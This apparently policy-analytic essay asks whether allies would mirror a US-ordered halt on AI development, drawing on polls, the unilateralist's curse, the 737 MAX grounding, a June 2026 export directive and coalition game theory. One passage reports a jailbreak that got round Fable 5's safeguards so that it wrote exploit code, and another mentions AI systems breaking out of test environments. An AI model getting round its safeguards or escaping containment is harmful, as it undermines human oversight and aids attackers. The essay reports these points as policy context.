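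By autumn 2026 some allies were officially more worried than Washington. Trump was calling fears about AI a hoax, while von der Leyen was proposing to help the main laboratories slow down. If the European Commission put the danger at 4% and Washington put it at 1%, the Commission's estimate would be above the 3.3% threshold of the ally in the example, and Washington's would be below its own threshold of 1.7%. Europe would then be willing to mirror an order that Washington would not give. But the Commission's concern is a poor guide to what a national government would do, because France and Germany have their own companies to protect.

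The American public is at least as worried about AI as the publics of allied countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) presents a Pew Research Center survey of 37 countries. According to country figures that the Russian news agency APN took from it, 53% of Australians, 52% of Americans and 50% of Canadians were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. South Korea was one of the few countries where more people were excited than concerned, although 76% of South Koreans expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created. A 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries found that only 16% of South Koreans were mainly concerned, compared with about half of Americans, Italians and Australians.

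Other surveys also find people in continental Europe less negative about AI than people in English-speaking countries, though the ranking of individual countries varies. The polling company Mandate asked nearly 14,000 people in nine countries about AI, according to Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*. Half of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI was already having a negative effect on society, compared with 35% in the seven continental countries. Between 41% and 45% of respondents in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral or didn't know. Public First, a British research firm, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that the United States and Canada were the most negative about AI's effect on society, followed by France, Britain and Germany. Many respondents said AI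 "taking control" was a major source of anxiety.

The wording of a question can change whether a survey finds mostly positive or mostly negative views. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) describes a Gallup survey that also covered 37 countries and came out five days after Pew's. It found more optimism than concern overall, though worry was high in Western countries. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys and finds that many people choose a middle answer if they can, as 37% did in a recent Pew survey. All five still found more negative views than positive ones, so it is fairly clear that American opinion leans negative, but less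 clear how strongly.

Questions about human extinction produce an even wider range:

- In August 2025, between 9% and 16% of people in nine Western countries put robots or AI among the three likeliest causes of human extinction, according to YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*. Between 53% and 65% chose nuclear war.
- In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, as Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports.
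- By 30 September 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Some of the increase is probably real, because the last poll followed the summer's warnings and incidents. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes a rise in Britain in the same month. But people say they are concerned about an outcome much more readily than they call it likely, and they are even less ready to name it ahead of nuclear war. None of these percentages is an estimate of p, because a person who is concerned about extinction may think its probability is 1% or 50%.

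Fear of AI also does not turn directly into pressure on a government. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll put AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high. In Canada, a poll found that people named AI as one of the greatest threats to the country, but the government's November budget put billions into AI and data centres, according to *Federal Budget Announces Billions to Boost AI and Build Data Centres* (LeBrun, 2026). In the United States, 64% of Americans said in an October survey that AI was developing too fast, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), but Trump resisted a slowdown because he feared that China would gain.

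National averages also hide most of the disagreement. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 2024 data from 29 countries and found that only 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes was between countries, with the rest between people in the same country. Their questions concerned jobs, driverless cars and robotic surgery, so the share could be different for catastrophic risk. Still, an ally's answer to a halt request may depend more on which party is in office than on national character. In the United States, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives are concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In 2023 the figures were 42% and 45%.

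### Why an ally might discount the first alarm

Even an ally that trusts the issuing state's honesty has a statistical reason to doubt its estimate of the danger. If many governments assess the same danger and each makes some error, the first to act will tend to be one that overestimated the danger.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, set out the general problem. Several agents can each take some action that affects all of them. Every agent wants to act only if the action is good for everyone, but nobody knows its true value, V. Each one sees V plus a random error. If V is negative, the action is a mistake, and an agent makes that mistake when its error is large enough to push its estimate above zero. The chance of this for one agent is

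q = 1 − F(−V)

where F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. The chance that at least one of N agents acts is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^N

Suppose a halt would do more harm than good (V = −1), and errors in estimating V follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single government then has a 16% chance of judging the halt worthwhile. With five governments, the chance that at least one does is 58%. No government in the model is selfish or biased, but the group acts too often because the most favourable estimate decides whether it acts.

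The same selection affects the reported danger. Suppose the true probability of catastrophe is 2% and governments' estimates are scattered around it with a standard deviation of one percentage point.

| Governments making an estimate | Chance that at least one orders a mistaken halt (V = −1) | Average of the highest estimate of danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 29% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 58% | 3.2% |
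| 10 | 82% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 97% | 3.9% |

An ally with a threshold of 3.3% would halt if it took the highest of ten estimates at face value. If it corrected for the selection, its estimate would return to about 2% and it would refuse, even if it suspected no hidden motive.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents should allow for the problem by asking, before they act, how good the action would be if their own estimate were the most favourable of all. In their example, the action's true value varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The best rule is to act only on estimates above 0.54 when there are two agents, and above 1 when there are four. Governments could also pool their evidence, hold a vote, or leave the decision to an institution they all accept. In mid-1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different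 organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The suspension held until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) doubts that the problem is serious in most of public life, because negotiations and regulators already force people to share what they know. He makes exceptions for small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three categories. He argues that with little past data, estimates of an extreme danger depend heavily on the model behind them and can differ widely. In the example above, doubling the scatter to two percentage points would raise the average highest estimate among ten governments from 3.5% to about 5.1%, so the ally would have to discount that estimate more.

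### When the discount would be a mistake

The argument assumes that the first state to act had the highest estimate of the danger, but that state may just have had the lowest threshold for stopping. In the earlier example, the issuing state halted at 2% because its halt removed 60% of the risk, while its ally held the same belief and continued, so there was no error to correct. The United States hosts most of the world's AI compute, so an American halt would be more likely than a British one to reflect a low threshold.

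The expected exaggeration also depends on how many governments could have gone first. Many could issue an order, but few could stop enough work to make it worthwhile. If only the United States and China could, the expected exaggeration in the example falls from 1.5 percentage points to 0.6. If everyone had always expected Washington to decide first, its estimate would be an ordinary one rather than the highest of a group.

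An ally should also find out whether the issuing state has already corrected for the unilateralist's curse. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that the curse is not inherent in collective action, because rational agents take it into account. If a government has raised its threshold for ordering a halt to account for the curse, an ally should discount its judgment less, because applying the full discount would correct the same error twice.

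Independent evidence is the best remedy for this problem. If the ally's own institute tests different models with different methods and puts the danger at 4%, that result does not suffer from the same selection, provided the institute would have reported a low figure just as readily. But ten governments that read the same METR report do not provide ten independent confirmations. Their estimates will be close together, so the highest will not be far above the rest, but all ten will be wrong if the report is wrong.

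The same reasoning applies to governments that continue. When the true danger is 2%, the lowest of the ten governments' estimates in the example averages about 0.5%. If all ten are free to go on developing AI, the one that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to do so. Bostrom and colleagues describe the equivalent problem for plans that need everyone's cooperation, which any one party can spoil. In their example from Norse myth, the goddess Hel agrees to release the god Baldr from the underworld if everything in the world weeps for him, and one giantess refuses. A halt that needs every major developer to take part is a plan of this kind. An ally about to refuse should therefore doubt its own low estimate of the danger as much as the issuing state's high one. National laws do not solve the problem, because the most permissive nation will still allow the work.

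The two errors also have different consequences. Bostrom and colleagues find that the curse is milder when an action can be undone, although undoing it may still waste resources and the harm may come before anyone notices the mistake. A government can lift an unnecessary halt after six months, having lost some money and some ground to its rivals, but it cannot reverse a catastrophe. This difference favours a smaller discount for a short halt than for a permanent ban.

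History gives little support for always siding with the majority. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many advances began with dissenters whom their contemporaries opposed, and that following their principle might have kept Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue that unilateral action has usually been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. An ally should probably use the argument only to ask for the evidence and somewhat lower the issuing state's estimate of the danger, not to treat acting first as proof of panic.

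### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators faced a comparable choice over the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, and almost all of them grounded it within days. On 10 March a nearly new Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, less than five months after another had crashed in Indonesia. The two accidents killed 346 people. Investigators later traced both to a malfunction of the same flight-control software, but regulators made their decisions before they had that proof.

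| Date in March 2019 | Who acted | What they had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | China, then Indonesia | Two crashes of one new type; no finding yet on the second |
| 12 | More than 20 authorities, including Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU | The similarity of the crashes; for the EU, also its lack of direct access to the investigation |
| 13 | More than 30 others, including Canada and the United States | New evidence of similarities between the two flights |

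China grounded its 96 Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, about a quarter of all those delivered. The same day, the US Federal Aviation Administration said that the aircraft was airworthy and that it had no evidence to justify action. Canada's transport minister, Marc Garneau, said on 12 March that a grounding would be premature and that he would fly on the aircraft himself. He reversed his decision the next day after receiving new information, and Trump announced the American grounding a few hours later. By 18 March all 387 aircraft were out of service.

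The United States, where Boeing built the aircraft, was one of the last large countries to ground it. American regulators may have given more weight to technical proof, but the United States also had more to lose, and Boeing's chief executive had assured Trump by telephone that the aircraft was safe. Regulators elsewhere could act on weaker evidence because a mistaken grounding would do little harm. Airlines had other aircraft, and the order could end as soon as investigators ruled out a common fault. The EU's regulator counted its lack of access to the investigation as a reason to ground the aircraft, but an ally with a large AI industry might treat a similar lack of information as a reason to delay a halt.

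A grounding also protected a country whether or not other countries joined. Once a regulator had closed its airspace to the MAX, no MAX could crash there, so r was close to 1 for accidents on its territory. With r at 1, L at 1,000 and a cost of 1, the action threshold is 0.1%. An ally that halts AI development reduces its own risk by much less, because a dangerous system built elsewhere could still harm it.

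Each new grounding made holding out less attractive. An aircraft is little use on an international route if one end is closed to it, and some flights had to turn back in midair when European regulators acted. In AI, each halt would make continuing more attractive, since a laboratory that continues gains customers and staff from those that have stopped. The speed of the groundings is therefore weak evidence that an AI halt would spread in the same way, even with equally clear warnings.

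China did not overreact when it acted first in 2019. A regulator that discounted its decision for being the first would have let a defective aircraft keep flying. But the dozens of orders that followed were not independent judgements, because each one made it harder for the remaining regulators to explain why they were waiting.

The stop also lasted longer than it first seemed it would. The American order lasted 20 months, China's airlines did not resume flying the MAX until January 2023, and the direct cost to Boeing was about $20 billion. An ally that remembers this may use a higher C for a "temporary" AI halt than the issuing state does.

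## Suspicion that a halt protects the issuing country's lead

A halt that froze every laboratory in its present position would keep the leading country in front. A government that wanted to keep that lead would describe the danger much as a frightened government would, so an ally has to judge the motive behind a halt as well as the evidence for it. Allies faced similar questions about motive twice in 2026. In June, Washington cut foreigners off from two leading American models, and in September the head of the company that made them asked the whole industry to slow down.

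### The June directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two models that share one underlying system. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of organisations that look for and repair software weaknesses under Project Glasswing. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Anthropic would need a licence to send either model abroad or to give a foreign person in the United States access to it, and the rule also applied to the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off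 for everyone.

The stated reason was national security. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had found a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards. It led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials feared that anybody could use Fable, the public model, to gain access to Mythos's hacking abilities. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that reviewers at the National Security Agency also had concerns. An administration official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks.

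Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and said that other public models could find the same weaknesses without one. When Anthropic later tested this, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that officials gave a more alarming account, claiming that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked Mythos's full cyber abilities. A senior official also accused Anthropic of dismissing the first warnings. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had never refused to fix anything, and that officials had asked it to take Fable down within 90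 minutes without giving details.

The choice of target was just as contentious. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) notes that the freeze did not apply to OpenAI's leading models, which had shown comparable abilities, and that the Pentagon and other American agencies kept using Anthropic's most advanced ones. People close to the matter said that agencies inside the Commerce Department had tested and approved Fable only days before the freeze. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, recounts that Trump had already told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company tried to keep the models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Some observers therefore saw the June order as further punishment.

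The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department fairly often sends private letters like this one to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never sent one so broad. It adds that the department could have ended the speculation about its motives by saying what the threat was, how a company could remove it, and whether other models might face the same treatment.

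Protecting the American lead does not explain the order especially well. The order took a leading American company's newest products off the market at home as well as abroad. In Kahn's article, the AI critic Gary Marcus predicts that it would make investors nervous and send Chinese-born researchers back to China. Dean Ball, who had worked briefly in the same administration, could not tell whether the order was a campaign against one company or extreme caution about national security. He found it absurd that a government willing to sell advanced AI chips to China should bar Britain from American models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that within weeks Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, which weakened the theory that only Anthropic was a target.

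On 26 June the Commerce Department let some American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised the US government earlier access to new models, staff to help test them, and quick warning of serious jailbreaks. The department kept the right to bring the controls back. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote that his officials had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. In AI research the word usually means that a system does what people intend, so an ally hoping for a neutral safety measure would notice that Lutnick used it to refer to American interests.

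### How allies reacted to the directive

Keir Starmer's government spent several days lobbying the White House to exempt British citizens and companies from the ban. Koopman's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (2026) cites a source who told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment, and officials who thought Washington was more likely to lift the ban for everyone than for one ally. Another official said that exempting even a G7 member would be "completely illogical", according to Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026), a blog's copy of a New York Post story.

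The official had a point, since a hacker in London could use the same jailbreak as a hacker anywhere else, including Texas. Yet the order put no limit on American users. Britain lost access even though its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

The European Commission said on 14 June that it was examining the suspension's effect on European users, and that measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners. The next day its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). She wanted the EU to quickly reduce its dependence on foreign technology. RTL's *L'IA ce n'est pas le Far West* (2026) reports that France's minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, saw a benefit in the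 suspension because she expected it to help Europe become less dependent.

Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, asked the United States to explain the suspension, according to EFE's *Japón pide explicaciones a EE.UU. por restricciones de uso de la IA* (2026).

Canadian prime minister Mark Carney said that "nobody has done anything wrong", but that Canada would be doing something wrong if it failed to learn the lesson and diversify (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). He compared the problem to his country's reliance on the American market, which takes more than 70% of Canadian exports.

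The G7 leaders met at Evian in France that week. Several delegations talked to Lutnick about giving "trusted partners" wider access to advanced models, according to Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss ‘Trusted Partners’ Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models*. The partners might be countries or companies. An agreement would have let allies use the models to strengthen their cyber defences, which was also the purpose of Project Glasswing.

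In these statements the allies objected to being treated as foreigners and to depending on a supplier that a single letter could cut off. They did not accuse Washington of inventing the danger, but they will still be more suspicious next time, because they have seen the United States respond to a security problem by shutting out its allies while its own agencies carried on. They also have a new reason to value a laboratory at home, which raises G.

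The complaint continued after the controls ended. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) quotes Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, who wanted trusted partners to take part in setting common standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". A European Commission spokesman said that the EU's laws were not up for negotiation. Despite their suspicion, the EU and several European governments co-operated where they had something to gain. Only the week before, they had joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure the supply of chips and minerals.

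### The call for a slower pace in September

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay asking leading developers to improve their models more slowly. He also wanted independent evaluators permanently stationed in each company, and an exemption from competition law so that the companies could work together on safety measures. Anthropic would admit such evaluators whatever its rivals did. Forsdick (2026), in *‘Our industry sees the risks and is concerned’*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported a slower pace.

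To many Europeans, the US calls for a slowdown looked like an agreement among the leading companies to protect their lead. *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026) collected the replies. The French finance minister, Roland Lescure, said he could "clearly see their self-interest" in having everyone behind them slow down. Mistral accused some incumbents of using the moment to strengthen their market position through favourable regulation, and said the risks had been clear for months. Ben Brooks, head of public policy at the German company Black Forest Labs, warned that using "arbitrary thresholds" to enforce a gap between large laboratories and newcomers would discourage open innovation near the frontier. Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI at Darmstadt, said it is no longer genuine regulation if a few large companies decide what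 counts as dangerous, choose the inspectors and escape competition law.

Germany's digital ministry rejected a stop as unrealistic because Europe needs digital sovereignty, an objection that would hold even if Amodei's motives were pure. The ministry's spokesman still took the developers' warnings seriously, according to the Chinese news site ifeng, which relayed an earlier Reuters report. He said that systems able to break out of test environments would be a new kind of threat needing a new policy response, that effective regulation would require both the United States and China, and that Germany was raising the subject in the G7.

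Von der Leyen said on 16 September that the EU's AI rules put it in a position to shape global efforts against the risks. Her offer to help the laboratories slow down made the Commission's answer to Amodei rather different from the French finance ministry's.

Support in Europe came largely from executives at American companies. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in Britain and northern Europe, said that slowing down was important but needed enforcement across countries. Samer Abu-Ltaif, Microsoft's president for the region, supported regulation but worried about differing national rules. Their statements are not much evidence that independent European companies wanted a slowdown. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of the French-American company Hugging Face, endorsed the proposal's independent evaluators but wanted to accelerate rather than slow down.

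Mistral held its view before either event. franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026) reports that on 10 June, two days before the directive, Arthur Mensch accused OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting regulation so that competitors could not catch up. The charge is common in Washington too. David Sacks, who was Trump's adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of trying to capture regulators by spreading fear. Mensch and Sacks have opposite interests in who wins the race, but both would benefit if nobody imposed the rules Anthropic prefers.

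Neither event was a halt order. The June directive stopped people from using two finished models but left Anthropic free to train the next one. The September appeal came from a company, and Trump rejected it, so Lescure was commenting on Amodei's motives, not the American government's. Nobody asked an ally to issue a matching order either time. The reactions show which suspicions already exist, but a government might respond differently if the United States had first halted its own laboratories and then shown its evidence.

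### What an ally can infer from the order

An ally can treat a halt order as evidence of danger, but the strength of that evidence depends on how readily the issuing state would give the order without one. Suppose the ally begins with a 10% belief that a grave danger exists, and thinks that the issuing state would order a halt 90% of the time if it did. Let b be the chance that the issuing state would order a halt for advantage if there were no grave danger. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the ally's belief after the order:

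(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × b)

If b is 30%, this is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27) = 25%. If b is 5%, it is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or about 67%.

Suppose also that a grave danger means a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that otherwise the chance is zero. Before the order, the ally's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, p, was 1%. Afterwards it is 2.5% for a suspicious ally and 6.7% for a trusting one. The base-case action threshold is 3.3%, so the suspicious ally refuses to mirror the order and the trusting one agrees, although they have the same costs and began with the same belief about AI. The ally's decision changes when its belief that the danger is grave reaches one third, which happens when b is 20%.

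Even the suspicious ally takes the danger more seriously than before. It just doesn't move far enough, and an ally that started with more evidence of its own would not need to move so far:

| Belief in a grave danger before the order | p afterwards if b is 30% | p afterwards if b is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| 20% | 4.3% | 8.2% |

If b is 30%, any ally whose initial belief was above about 14% would mirror the order. A government with a national testing institute can therefore rely less on the issuing state's honesty.

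The issuing state's past conduct affects b. If an ally thinks the state is equally likely to be sincere, with b at 5%, or opportunistic, with b at 30%, the average is 17.5%. After the order, p is then about 3.6%, just enough for the ally to halt. If an episode like the one in June then persuades the ally that the chance of opportunism is 70%, b rises to 22.5% and p falls to about 3.1%. When the ally is close to its threshold, a fairly small loss of trust is enough to change its decision.

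A halt order can be more convincing when it comes from a government that was reluctant to issue one. Suppose an administration that has called fears about AI a hoax would order a halt only 30% of the time if the danger were grave, and 1% of the time if it were not. Its order would raise the ally's belief that the danger is grave to 77%, and p to 7.7%. Trump's hostility to a slowdown makes an American order unlikely, but it would also make such an order harder for allies to dismiss.

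The calculation leaves out honest mistakes. A government that mistakenly believed there was a danger would also order a halt, so an ally should include that possibility in b. The calculation also assumes that the ally can estimate how often another state would act for advantage, but the ally has no record of earlier halts. In practice, it would have to judge from the wording of the order.

### Features of an order that feed suspicion

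A compute threshold can preserve the leading country's advantage. Suppose the leading country's best model took 100 units of compute to train and the ally's best took 40. A ban on training runs above 50 units would leave the leader with a model that nobody else is allowed to match, which is the arrangement Brooks objected to. A ban on all new frontier training would keep the gap at 100 to 40, while a ban only on runs above 100 would let the ally catch up.

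The last version is the easiest to defend against a charge of self-interest, but it may not be the safest. Work would continue in the ally's laboratories, possibly at an already dangerous level, and the leader would have a closer rival when the halt ended. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a closer rival gives the leader a reason to take fewer precautions. An issuing state could instead set the limit at 50 and withdraw its own larger model from service. This would hurt its customers, but the rule would apply to what the leader already has.

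Exemptions for military projects raise b because they let the issuing state keep the most valuable part of what it asks others to give up. They also reduce the safety benefit, since a system that escapes from a defence laboratory is just as dangerous as one that escapes from elsewhere. The June order created a milder version of this problem by letting American agencies keep using models that allied governments could not. European governments had seen something similar in 1982, when Washington tried to stop them from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline while American farmers kept selling grain to Moscow. An ally with its own armed forces may well want a military exemption too, and the two governments will then easily agree on an order that stops little AI development.

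A state can have good reasons to keep its evidence secret, since intelligence agencies protect their sources and publishing a working jailbreak would help criminals. But a state with no evidence can also say that the details are secret, so the claim does not lower b. In June even Anthropic received only verbal evidence at first. An issuing state could show the material to a few allied experts without publishing it. The British institute's earlier work on Fable suggests that this is practical for tests of models, though it would be harder for reports from spies.

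The issuing state can lift an order without an end date whenever it suits that state best, perhaps when its own next system is ready to train. The June controls were to last until Washington considered itself secure, and American organisations got Mythos back first. An order that lapses after six months unless both governments renew it would be less open to abuse, though either one could then end it too early.

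Each of these features can have an innocent explanation, and a government writing an order in a hurry might include them all. An ally should give them more weight if the issuing state refuses to change them when asked.

### Signals that an opportunist would avoid

A costly signal is an act that persuades because someone with a different motive would lose too much by doing it. The economist Michael Spence analysed the idea in 1973 using the example of job applicants, who can show ability through education if studying is harder for less able people. States that issue a halt, by contrast, differ mainly in what they hope to gain from it.

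In the earlier example, the issuing state's halt removes 60% of the risk of a loss of 1,000, but the state loses 10 by halting. If it knows of a grave danger, with a 10% chance of catastrophe, the halt is worth 0.1 × 0.6 × 1,000 − 10 = 50. If there is no grave danger, assume the halt still brings it a net gain of 8 by preserving its lead. Allies could then tell the two cases apart if the state also took a measure that reduced its payoff by between 8 and 50, since it would gain overall only if the danger were real. A speech or a summit that reduced its payoff by 2 would not help them, because the state would come out ahead in either case.

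The issuing state's most obvious way to signal sincerity is to stop its own leading projects first. A leader gains from a general freeze but loses ground if it stops alone, so a halt already in force is more convincing than an offer to stop once everyone else has. But this signal takes time. At the earlier value of one unit for each month of lead, the issuing state would have to wait nine months for its sacrifice to exceed 8 units if allied laboratories worked at full speed, and about 17 months if they worked at half speed. A government that really feared a catastrophe would not want to leave foreign projects running that long just to prove its sincerity.

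Foreign inspection is faster. If the ally's experts can enter the leading laboratories, read the logs and see what the chips are doing, they will probably discover a false halt within weeks. They will also learn about the leader's methods, which a state trying to protect its lead would prefer to hide. The issuing state could offer inspection unconditionally, as a signal, or as part of a deal for mutual inspection. Either way, it would have to admit inspectors to its best-connected companies and its military projects, because an ally will assume that anything closed to inspectors is still running.

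Sharing the benefits of existing models would also help. During a halt, the leader's best model may remain the best in the world for a long time, and whoever controls access to it has power over everyone else. An issuing state could promise allies the same access as its own agencies and companies for as long as the halt lasts. This promise would be a much smaller sacrifice for a government worried about the next generation of models than for one that wanted to exploit the current generation. After June, however, allies would probably want a commitment that a commerce secretary could not cancel with a letter.

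The reactions in September offer a little evidence that such measures work. Delangue rejected the slowdown, which would have restrained everyone, but accepted the evaluators, whom Anthropic had promised to admit regardless of what others did. One executive's opinion is weak evidence, and Hugging Face may simply like outside testing. In November Anthropic delayed training its own next model by six weeks. Rivals could carry on, so the delay is hard to explain as an attempt to hold them back, although it was a modest sacrifice for a company of that size.

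None of these signals would correct an honest overestimate of the danger, so an ally still needs to see the evidence itself.

### Self-interest and a real danger can coexist

Even if Lescure is right about the American companies' interests, their warnings may still be true. A leading developer can want to keep its lead and also fear what it is building. Its staff may even understand the danger better than outsiders do, since they see the newest systems months before anyone else.

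In an older example from the 1980s, some European officials and chemical companies suspected that American concern about chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, was a cover for the plans of DuPont, an American manufacturer working on substitutes. DuPont did stand to gain from a switch to new products, but the gases were also destroying the ozone layer.

In the signalling calculation, a selfish motive weakens the order as evidence of danger only to the extent that it raises b, the probability of a halt when there is no danger. A government might enjoy keeping its lead and still find a halt far too expensive to order for that reason alone, in which case b would be low. Almost any halt will benefit somebody, so an ally would be mistaken to discount the order merely because it found a selfish benefit.

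The critics also have interests. Mistral and Black Forest Labs would lose from rules that held newcomers back, and a French finance minister has reason to care about Mistral's prospects. Their suspicion suits those interests, just as the warnings suit Anthropic's. In its statement, Mistral assumed the risks were real and questioned why the American companies were raising them now.

An ally can consider the frozen ranking separately from the danger of AI. The frozen ranking is a loss to the ally's own industry, already included in the mirroring condition as G, and a negotiator can try to reduce it by seeking a different threshold for the halt or a share in the leader's technology. The ally can judge the danger on the evidence. If its own scientists put the probability of catastrophe above its threshold, it has reason to stop even if it is sure the issuing state is acting for the wrong reasons.

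## When an ally can leave the sacrifice to others

A halt that prevents a catastrophe protects every country, including those whose laboratories kept working. Economists call such a benefit a public good, because no country can be excluded from it and one country's safety doesn't reduce another's. An ally that accepts the danger and trusts the issuing state may still refuse to mirror the order, because it expects to enjoy the safety without halting its own work. This free-riding has long been an obstacle to climate agreements. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) look to climate change, nuclear safety and global health for lessons about advanced AI.

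The temptation to free-ride depends on how the separate halts combine. Economists had usually assumed that contributions to a public good add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. A weakest-link good is only as large as the smallest contribution. On a low island where each resident builds the stretch of dyke along their own land, the sea comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the others are. A best-shot good depends only on the largest contribution. If one laboratory discovered how to make AI safe and published the method, nobody else would need to discover it.

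A halt needs restraint from many parties, so one state cannot achieve it alone, however hard it tries. Everyone's safety depends either on the total restraint across states or on the state that restrains itself least.

### If every stop removes part of the risk

In a simple model, ten identical states each do a tenth of the dangerous work. Each time a state stops, every state gains 3 from the reduced risk, and the state that stops loses 8. A state that stops alone ends up 5 worse off, so it carries on. If all ten stopped, each would gain 10 × 3 − 8 = 22. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if everyone cooperated.

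The ten could sign an agreement, but no world government can make them join. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) examined which agreements can survive without outside enforcement. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) sets out a simple version of the problem, in which the members decide together whether to stop and each outsider decides for itself. Members stop only if the benefit they give one another exceeds the cost of stopping. In this example, that takes more than 8/3 members, so at least three.

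| States in the agreement | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 9 |
| 10 | 22 | – | 27 |

Only the coalition of three is stable. If one member left, the other two would each get 6 − 8 = −2 by continuing to halt, so they would stop halting and the leaver would get nothing. In a coalition of four, a member that leaves gets 9 instead of 4, because the remaining three still gain by halting. A coalition of all ten loses members for the same reason until three remain. The ten states then gain 66 in total, instead of the 220 they would gain if all of them halted.

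The outsiders do nine times as well as the members. Every state would therefore prefer that others form the coalition, but would rather join than have no coalition. If the issuing state is one of the three members, it needs two allies, and each of the nine candidates can wait to see whether others volunteer.

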